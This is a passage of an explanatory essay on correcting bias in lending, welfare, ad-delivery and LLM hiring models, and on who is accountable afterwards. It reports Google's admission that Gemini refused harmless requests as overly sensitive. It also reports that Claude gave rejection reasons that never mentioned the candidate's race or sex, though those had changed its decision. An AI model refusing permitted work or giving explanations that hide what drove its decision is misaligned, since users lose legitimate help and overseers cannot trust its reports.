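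The study covers only tabular data and only one aim, equal error rates. Its results for the medical survey have wide margins of error. When Cruz and Hardt repeated the five census tasks with only Black and white people, two of the tasks had almost no disparity to remove. Their comparison also doesn't account for the fact that group-specific thresholds require the lender to know every applicant's group when it decides and to treat people with equal scores differently. A model trained under a fairness constraint can avoid the first requirement and sometimes the second.

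### When thresholds cannot work

Cruz and Hardt point out that earlier theory predicted their result. Hardt and colleagues had proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its outputs is close to the best way to equalise error rates. But in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed cases in which adjusting outputs fails badly.

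A lender with 500 applicants in each of two groups illustrates one of their cases. In the first group 450 repay, and in the second 50 do. In both groups, 80% of those who repay have a steady job, compared with 20% of those who default.

| Applicants | Repaid | Defaulted | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, steady job | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| First group, no steady job | 90 | 40 | 69% |
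| Second group, steady job | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Second group, no steady job | 10 | 360 | 3% |

A yes-or-no model that makes as few errors as possible will approve everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, making 100 errors. Its answers contain no information except the applicant's group, so the lender can equalise the error rates only by approving everyone, nobody or a random selection, which produces about 500 errors. Approving everyone with a steady job instead would have satisfied equalized odds with only 200 errors.

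The lender can avoid this failure by having the model output the chances in the last column. The lender could then set a threshold of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second, which would approve exactly the people with steady jobs.

Scores don't help if the model is too simple. Suppose the lender limits its model to one variable. The model will use group, because group predicts repayment slightly better than employment does. Everyone in a group then gets the same score, so no threshold can separate people with steady jobs from the rest.

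Woodworth and colleagues concluded that training has to take fairness into account. They proposed constraining the model first and then correcting its outputs with fresh records, but they also proved that finding the best yes-or-no classifier under a fairness constraint is computationally hard. Cruz and Hardt found no such failure of correcting only the outputs among their 11,000 models. They think gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, already gives nearly the best possible scores on large tables. A lender with a few thousand records and a simple formula has less reason to assume this.

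### Corrections to models trained on synthetic records

Some organisations can't train models on real records. A hospital may share only synthetic records, which software generates from statistics about real patients, with noise added to the statistics to protect privacy. The noise can distort the data on small groups most. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested which corrections still work on models trained on such records. They tried three corrections that change the data, two that change the training and three that change the outputs, on four datasets and at twelve levels of privacy.

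One study scored each result from 0 (perfect) to 1 by combining its shortfall in predictive performance with its disparity, then compared the best method at each point of intervention. Changing the outputs did better than changing the data in 72.8% of comparisons and better than changing the training in 79.2%, but the average margins were small, at about 0.02 and 0.03. An organisation also has to choose its method in advance, so it may not get the best result at any stage.

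Angelozzi and Arcolezi think output corrections did best because they use whatever information survives in the predictions, while corrections to the data or the training have to be learned from distorted records. The researchers tuned the output corrections on a separate set of real records, which seemed to give them an advantage, but they still did best when tuned on privacy-protected records instead.

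The output corrections were also more reliable. One data method, which rewrites each record to hide the person's group, sometimes gave every record in the COMPAS data the same outcome, so no model could learn from it. Constrained training kept most of the accuracy but narrowed the gaps less.

Whether the corrections helped depended on the measure of fairness. Across all methods, they reduced the gap between groups in true positive rates in 72.6% of cases, in approval rates in 74.4%, and in overall accuracy in only 40%. On average, they widened the accuracy gap by two percentage points. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used mostly default settings and tested only problems with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome.

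### One correction in eight settings

Narla applied one threshold method, which aimed at demographic parity, to eight sets of predictions on matters such as reoffending, loan defaults and students' grades. Each set was tested with two or three kinds of model, giving 21 cases. Narla measured the gap in positive predictions between the most and least favoured groups. The gap fell in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, and rose in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5.

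Narla traced all five failures, out of 14, to how the gaps were measured or the thresholds chosen, so they may not contradict Cruz and Hardt's results. The table gives the gap in percentage points before and after the correction.

| Case | First result | Result after the check |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 to 71.4 | 38.5 to 18.7 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 to 71.4 | 20.2 to 16.3 |
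| Census income, logistic regression | 30.1 to 34.8 | 30.1 to 11.4 |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 to 37.3 | 30.2 to 7.8 |
| Students, random forest | 23.5 to 36.3 | 23.5 to 0.7 |

In the first four cases, Narla's check excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and a group of one can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. Excluding such groups makes the measurement steadier, but then nobody can tell whether the model treats those eight people fairly.

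The random forest for students had fitted its training records perfectly. Narla had chosen the thresholds on those same records, so they worked poorly for new students. Choosing them on held-out records almost removed the gap. Cruz and Hardt had used separate records from the start.

Corrections did fail in nearly fair cases, but the failures were small. The gap rose from 0.5 points to 1.6 in one case, from 0.9 to 3.1 in another and from 1.8 to 1.9 in the third, all far below the ten points that Narla treats as broadly acceptable. The first two cases came from loans to agricultural businesses, where the groups were types of company. Narla's advice to measure the gap before correcting it is sensible, but four cases are too few to establish a cut-off.

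The 14 cases are not all independent either, because two of the eight evaluations use the same law school records. Counting those records once gives 6 successes in 11 or 7 in 12, depending on which of the two evaluations is kept. After the check on group size, the figures become 10 in 11 or 11 in 12.

Narla also changed the models and their thresholds at the same time. The original models used the standard threshold, while the corrected ones used thresholds chosen to perform equally well on both outcomes, however rare one of them was. For consumer loans, one original model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely to default 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter, but it flagged under 4% of borrowers in every quarter. The corrected model flagged all quarters at almost equal rates, about 40%, when only 20% of borrowers default. Some of that increase may come from the new thresholds,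 and a lender that looked only at the ratio between quarters would have missed the increase.

### What these comparisons cannot detect

All these studies evaluate corrections against the recorded outcomes, so they would miss errors in those records, such as the false defaults in the lender's files. Sariola and colleagues could detect biased labels in hiring only because they had data from an audit study.

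The tests are also biased against models trained on corrected labels. Suppose the lender finds the false defaults, fixes them in its training data and retrains. The new model will predict repayment for more people in group B. Many of those predictions will count as errors against the uncorrected test records, so the model will score worse than one that had learned the staff's mistakes.

The studies leave out several of the strongest corrections, such as collecting more records, correcting labels and predicting a different outcome. Their data methods only reweight records or transform the variables to make them less informative about group membership. Cruz and Hardt's result is good evidence that a lender shouldn't transform its data when adjusting thresholds would be enough, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a hospital should stop predicting cost.

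Most of the tests also use training and test records from the same population, so they can't show what happens when new applicants differ from past ones. Amsterdam found this out by trying its model on live applications.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and may send it to an investigator, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. In 2019, it began designing a model, Smart Check, to choose which applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

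The city also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that more than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The labels could also reflect the caseworkers' prejudices.

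Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version show how much depends on the measure of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because needless investigations cause harm, and it wanted groups to bear that harm equally. By the last measure, the same model was less fair to Dutch applicants.

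The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reexamined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

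To correct the model, the city reweighted its training records by nationality and outcome, much as the lender did with group and repayment. This almost removed the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

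The Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, had objected to the whole plan and asked the city in March 2022 to stop, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, also objected, warning that balancing the results by migration background could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

In 2023 the city ran about 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications with problems. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot that November. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project,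 plus €35,000 on advice from Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's own analysis had found their decisions to be biased.

### Why the bias reversed

The excess investigations are the easiest failure to explain. A model trained on cases of which more than half deserved investigation will tend to give high scores to ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low and that raising it would have reduced the number of people flagged, but a low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

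Reweighting may have overcorrected the model by pushing it towards flagging fewer non-Western applicants, which fits the reversal by nationality. But the same reweighted model had treated the groups almost equally on the earlier applications, so either something else had changed or the difference was due to chance. The bias by gender also reversed, although the city had made no correction for it.

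The applicants in 2023 may have differed from those of two years earlier. Staff may also have judged them differently, since their decisions now had consequences. Staff decided which flags were wrong, so a change in their standards could alter the measured bias even if the model's scores stayed the same.

Chance could also account for part of the result. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, or 120. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 146 wrongly flagged women. A model equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

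The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. Lighthouse Reports had only aggregate results from the city, and the city could not recreate its original split between training and test records. Accounts of the pilot also differ. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry dates it from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports date it from June to August. Lighthouse Reports write that the model fully replaced the old process, which prevented a direct comparison with caseworkers, but the Pulitzer Center article says a person also reviewed each application.

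The pilot is strong evidence that a model can look balanced on past applications and fail on new ones. It is weaker evidence against reweighting in particular, because if Amsterdam had instead chosen separate thresholds on the earlier applications, they would have been applied to the same new applicants, after the same changes in how staff judged them.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta has used an output correction for longer, under court supervision. In June 2022 the US government sued the company over how it chose which Facebook users saw housing ads. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled by paying $115,054, the largest penalty then available, and agreeing to build a Variance Reduction System to narrow racial and other disparities in who saw the ads.

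Advertisers on Facebook compete in an automatic auction each time a user could see an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Meta changes the bid rather than this prediction. If too few women are seeing an ad, the system raises the bid for users when showing them the ad is likely to correct the imbalance, or lowers it for others.

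Its target is the mix of people who could have seen the ad, weighted by how many ads of any kind they saw in the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's target share and its actual share of views. If men and women should each receive half of the views but men receive 40%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%, which means a tenth of the views would have to go to men instead of women. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from their surnames and postcodes.

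The settlement requires that, among ads with at least 300 views, the variance by race be no more than 10% for at least 80.1% of ads and no more than 5% for at least 56.8%. In the period beginning in September 2023, Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance, confirmed figures of 81.3% and 58.8%. Guidehouse had found that Meta met its targets for sex and race in the first period, from January to April 2023. But Meta pays Guidehouse and supplies its data, and the firm runs no ads of its own.

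Imana and colleagues tested the correction with their own ads. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which turned on the correction. The ads were actually for things like golf, hair products and university courses, because Meta may reject housing ads that lack the label. Without the correction, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured it. With the correction, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was less variance by gender to correct, since it was already below 5% without the correction in 15 of the 18 pairs that measured it.

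Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's target for each ad, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads. The corrected ads may therefore have been further from the target than they appear. Even so, the correction gave very different ads similar audiences, as intended.

Corrected ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both of the groups compared saw it less. Hardt and colleagues defended separate thresholds by arguing that such thresholds shift the burden of poor predictions to the organisation making the decision. Here Meta makes the predictions and runs the auction, but advertisers pay more per person reached and fewer people see their ads.

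Some of that cost comes from Meta's design. Imana and colleagues divided an advertiser's budget between groups instead, and reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement's measure because it counts views rather than people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The measure also gives every ad above the minimum size equal weight, so Meta could meet its target while leaving the largest campaigns uncorrected. Using the sizes of political ads from 2024, they calculated that exempting the largest 19% of ads would exempt 79% of all views. They don't show that Meta has done this.

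According to the Justice Department, the court's oversight was to last until 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept to the targets since then. There is some reason to doubt it, because the correction was weaker for job and credit ads, which Meta included voluntarily and for which the court had set no targets. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under those labels, 55% to 60% of its viewers were Black, compared with about 43% under the housing label and 60% to 65% with no correction. They tested only one ad on three audiences.

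## Where large language models can be corrected, and by whom

The models discussed so far each make one kind of prediction, usually for an organisation that can retrain them. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and thousands of organisations may use the same one for different tasks, such as screening job applicants or assessing loans. A lender that rents such a model did not choose its training data, which does not include records of the lender's own borrowers. The lender writes a request, such as "approve or deny this application", attaches the applicant's file and reads the answer.

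The specification is therefore split between two organisations. The provider, which builds the model, decides what kinds of answer to reward in training. The deployer, which uses the model to make decisions, chooses what to ask and what information to include. If the deployer asks only for a yes or no, it gets no score and so has no threshold to adjust.

There are five main places to intervene.

| Place | What someone can change | Who can reach it |
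|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The text, mostly from the web, from which the model first learns | The provider |
| Later training | The examples, human preferences or written principles that shape its answers | The provider, or anyone who has the model's weights |
| Instructions | The request and the information that goes with it | The provider, the deployer and the user |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes as it reads a text | The provider, or anyone who has the weights |
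| Output filters | Which answers get through | The provider and the deployer |

Some companies publish their models' weights, so a lender can download and alter the model. Others sell only access, though they may allow customers limited further training. When a provider corrects a model, the change affects every use, including those for which the correction is wrong, whereas a correction by one deployer leaves the original fault in place for all the others.

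### Filtering the text a model learns from

Language models pick up stereotypes from text, so the provider might do best to remove the worst of it. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 snapshots of models at different stages of training. They used pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and counted how often a model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. A model with no preference would score 50%. In one small model, the score rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly level, even through later training. The preference was stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text.

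Yahia and colleagues' comparison of 25 mixtures of training text only weakly supports their conclusion that effective correction has to happen during pretraining. Leaving out Reddit text brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the overall score on one test by 3.70 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.85 for another. On the same test, the scores of ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting points varied by 3.94 points.

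Nobody had designed these mixtures to reduce bias, so a filter built for that purpose might do better. The later training in the study was also ordinary, so we can infer little from it about what training aimed at stereotypes could achieve. The scores measure which sentences a model assigns higher probability, which may not predict which job applicants it would favor.

There is also some evidence that later training can outweigh the effect of a filter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained with and without text about AI to see whether such text makes models more prone to misbehave. The difference largely disappeared after later training. The study didn't examine bias between groups, so it is only an analogy.

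### Training on human preferences

In later training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The provider then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some providers also write principles and have a model judge answers against them.

Early evidence suggested that this training changed what models wrote about race more than how they judged people. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. Without mentioning race, they asked 12 models to describe the person who wrote each version. They also asked the models directly about African Americans.

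GPT-3 had no preference training and its successor GPT-3.5 did, so the two were compared to see what that training had changed. On a favorability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that the models linked to African Americans by name rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while those they linked to speakers of African American English stayed at about −1.1. GPT-3.5 associated African Americans with words such as "brilliant" and speakers of the dialect with words such as "lazy".

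The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. In trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. They also matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs. No court would hold such a trial. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also have differed in more than preference training, but newer models show the same split between names and dialect.

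Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 were more likely to call a person hireable when a short biography used a Black name instead of a white one, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But when he rewrote people's self-introductions in African American English, all 19 became less likely to call them hireable, by an average of 30.5 points, though this result rests on only 15 pairs of introductions. Törnberg suggests that providers have overcorrected the bias that auditors can most easily check. He did not compare models before and after later training, so this remains a hypothesis.

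*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a larger audit of hiring, found a similar reversal for names. The study gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job openings, with only the name differing within each pair. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended a phone interview for white names 2.12 points more often than for Black names. Every later model either showed no significant difference or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant difference by race or sex.

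Gao and colleagues think changes in later training explain the reversal. The audit can't confirm this, since it includes only one model from 2023 and providers changed their pretraining data over the same period. It does show that a provider's updates can change which applicants an employer's software favours, even if the employer does nothing.

Preference training can also create differences between demographic groups. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that standard training improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. This was partly because the reward model scored the same answer higher when the request mentioned a white or male person.

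Researchers built about 2,500 pairs of requests that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it shouldn't, they trained the model to give answers of equal quality. To compare quality, they rewrote the answers about a man as if they were about a woman, used a reward model to score both sets against the woman's request, and then did the reverse. Any remaining gap therefore came from the answers, not from the effect of the request on the reward model's score. The training reduced the differences while preserving overall quality.

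A provider can also constrain the reward model, much as a lender might constrain a credit model. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) trained reward models under demographic parity or equalized odds and proved that the fairness of the reward carries over to the language model trained on it. The provider still has to choose one fairness measure for all its users, though an employer and a lender may have good reasons to want different ones.

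### Gemini's images

Google ran into this difficulty in February 2024, when it added a feature to its Gemini app for generating pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that the feature produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and often seemed to refuse to show white people. Google stopped it from generating images of people about three weeks after the launch.

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had wanted users who asked for pictures of football players, or of a person walking a dog, to see people of various ethnicities. Raghavan wrote that the tuning that produced this variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also wrote that the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests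 because it treated them as sensitive.

Raghavan doesn't say whether "tuning" meant further training, hidden instructions or both, so the case isn't evidence against either method specifically. It does show the risk of applying one correction to all uses. A request for football players leaves ethnicity open, but one for German soldiers in 1943 mostly determines it. Demir and colleagues tried to avoid this mistake by labelling the cases in which demographic information matters, but a provider can't label every request its customers will make.

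### Instructions that fail in a realistic setting

Deployers are better placed to know when race or sex is irrelevant, and the instruction is the easiest thing for them to change. An employer, for example, can tell the model not to discriminate. In early tests this seemed to work very well, but those tests gave the model little more than a résumé and a name.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such a test with 111 résumés of IT workers. They changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring. In this simple setting, the interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in all four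 open-weight models they tested.

They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. They kept the instructions against bias the same. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gaps by sex were generally smaller.

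The gap disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it came back when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They suspected that Meta's language about diversity determined the direction of the bias, but removing that language made little difference.

The explanations did not help detect the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. The explanation for the rejection included Baker's lack of experience at modern technology companies.

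*BiasFreeBench* (2025) found more support for instructions. Of the eight techniques it compared, those that changed the prompt generally reduced bias more than those that retrained the model. It attributes this to models relying more on the prompt than on what they learned in training. That may also be why the instructions failed in the hiring test, where the prompt also contained the careers page.

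### Instructions to a mortgage underwriter

The results for lending are no more encouraging. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) made 8,373 pairs from real American mortgage applications. The two versions in each pair had the same income, debts and loan, but one placed the home in a neighbourhood where many residents belonged to a minority and the other in a mostly white neighbourhood with similar relative income. They gave the pairs to four small open-weight models. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate. The table shows how many percentage points more often the other three refused the version from the minority neighbourhood.

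| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

No instruction reduced the gap in every model, and a general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusals. The general instruction made the models, taken together, more likely to give "Other" as a reason for refusing people in minority neighbourhoods, which gives an applicant no information about what to fix or dispute.

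These figures may exaggerate what would happen at a real lender. The models had no credit scores, and real lenders had refused every application. The researchers also used a text format that the models had not been trained on, which may have made the models follow the instructions less closely.

A simpler remedy in this case was for the lender to leave out the two lines in each file that gave the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents and its relative income. The two versions differed only in those lines, so without them the versions would have been identical and the gap would have been zero. A deployer should therefore look at what it sends the model before instructing the model to ignore some of it.

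Résumés are harder to clean because they contain so many clues to a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models again favoured the candidates whose alumni group suggested they were Black. Removing the college would also remove information that an employer may legitimately want.

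*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports five models' salary estimates for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in clues to gender, including names, titles, pronouns and descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Where the effect of names, titles and pronouns was large enough to detect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, so hiding the names would have left much of the gap.

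The question put to the model also matters. Most of the recent models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews, while those in the salary study suggested higher pay for men. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different résumés and mostly different models. But an employer that tested its model only on interviews could easily miss a gap in the salaries the model suggests.

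### Changing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal workings. When a language model processes a text, each layer turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. The average activations for texts about Black people and texts about white people differ somewhat, and the difference gives a direction that roughly represents race. They found such directions for race and gender using a set of invented scenarios, then applied them to the real résumés.

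For each direction, they replaced the activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, v · u measures how far the activation lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose the averages along the race direction are 4 for one group and 10 for the other, so that b is 7. A word with a value of 9 is moved to 7, and so is a word with a value of 3. The rest of the activation stays as it was. They made this change at every word and in every layer.

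In the realistic settings, the gaps fell below one point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all. The change also worked when the only clue to race was the college, although the researchers had found the race direction from other clues. The side effects varied by model. The table shows scores on a general knowledge test and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting, before and after the change.

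| Model | Knowledge test | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% to 79.8% | 39.7% to 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% to 75.2% | 79.6% to 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% to 76.2% | 83.1% to 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% to 69.5% | 53.5% to 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Even a gap of 15 points, the largest they report for any instruction, would have put the favoured group's original rate at 61%. The average rate after the change was 67%, so the model had also become more lenient. An employer using this method would need to check how many people it was now interviewing, as well as whether the groups' acceptance rates were equal.

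It is also uncertain how widely the method works. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, who roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but found that the correction carried over poorly to differently worded requests. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

The biggest limitation is access to a model's activations. Karvonen and Marks changed only the four open-weight models because they could not access the activations of GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. An employer that rents one of those three has to rely on the provider to make the change, or switch to a model it can run itself.

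### Filtering the answers

Any deployer can filter a model's answers, but a filter that checks one answer at a time will miss most of this bias, because a single file doesn't show that the decision would have been different under another name. The refusal of Todd Baker, for example, looks reasonable until someone compares it with the acceptance of Tamika Williams. Such a filter can still block slurs or send back a mortgage refusal that gives "Other" as its reason.

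A filter cannot select a balanced answer if the model never produces one. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) found this in a test that required models to balance the traits they wrote about. Generating several answers and filtering them met the requirement about as rarely as instructions alone, around 13% of the time for GPT-4o. Training a model directly on good examples raised compliance to 99.87%, while preference training on the same data reached only 4.51%. This was a narrow test of wording, but it suggests that different methods of "later training" can produce very different results.

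A deployer could make better use of the output stage by running each application twice, the second time with the name and pronouns swapped, and sending it to a person whenever the answers differ. This would have caught the 63 résumés on which Claude changed its decision. It would not catch a bias against dialect unless the deployer also varied the dialect, and the reviewer may be biased too.

### Few studies compare the places directly

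Few studies directly compare how well these corrections work, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested data filtering, later training, instructions and activation changes against the same bias in hiring or lending. One reason is cost. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) points out that pretraining a leading model is so expensive that researchers can often test cleaned data only by training a finished model further on it. It found that this was not enough on its own, partly because the model had already absorbed the biases.

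The closest comparison concerns dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models, given the beginning of a tweet in African American English, all preferred to continue it in standard English. Shifting the activations towards the dialect helped about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included instructions and a light form of retraining. But the study did not vary the pretraining data, and a model that continues a tweet in the same dialect might still recommend against hiring the person who wrote it.

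*BiasFreeBench* ranked instructions above retraining, while the dialect study ranked activation changes above both. They tested different biases in different ways, so an employer can't safely apply either ranking to its own hiring. It would learn more by using its own job descriptions and applicants to test the corrections it can make. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found small biases linked to names even in a model specialised for making decisions, and it recommends this kind of test, repeated after every update to the model.

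An update can also make an old adjustment harmful, as it did for the lender that retrained on accurate files but kept its old correction. If an employer had offset GPT-3.5's 2.12-point preference for white names and kept that adjustment after switching to GPT-4o-mini, which favoured Black names by 0.61 points, the employer would have favoured Black applicants by about 2.7 points.

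## Who answers for a decision once its model has been corrected

A lender that corrects its model will still refuse some applicants, and one of them may ask why. The loan officer who refused her may not know that anyone changed the model, and the engineer who changed it has probably never seen her file. Whether she gets a proper answer depends partly on where the lender made the correction.

Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a court, a regulator or a committee of MPs. This definition follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, who calls that someone a "forum". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the accountable person need not be the one at fault. A company director may have to answer for a model she did not work on, because of her position. Accountability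 also differs from liability, which is a duty to compensate the victim. A lender could pay the woman it refused without explaining the refusal.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to hold anyone to account. She described four barriers: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. A later paper by Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues examines how each barrier changes when a computer learns from data.

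The first barrier, many hands, arises when so many people build a system that nobody can tell who caused a harm. Learned models add the people who choose the data, define the target, train the model and monitor it. Many teams also start from a model that many people at another company built. If a lender uses such a model and it harms borrowers, the maker can say the lender misused it, and the lender can say the maker never stated its limits. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think engineers can learn to trace such harms.

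Programmers have long excused errors as bugs that no large program can avoid. The excuse is more plausible for learned models, because even good ones make mistakes. Suppose a developer says a program detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, and it misses a patient's tumour. The developer can reply that some errors were expected. If accuracy later drops well below 94%, the developer can call the drop a bug, though the cause may be negligence.

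People also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. With learned models, they can blame the mathematics too. In Cooper and colleagues' example, Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered the charge of bias by pointing to the conflict between measures of fairness. That conflict doesn't determine which measure a company should satisfy, so Northpointe still had to justify its choice.

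Companies claim ownership of their software but disclaim liability for what it does. Some refuse outside audits, saying their models are trade secrets. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal (2019) adds in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that American courts have often refused to let defendants see the code of software that produced evidence against them.

Cooper and colleagues find some encouragement in research on fairness. Computer scientists came to expect modellers to correct unfair predictions, though they could have dismissed them as bugs or as a drawback of using statistics.

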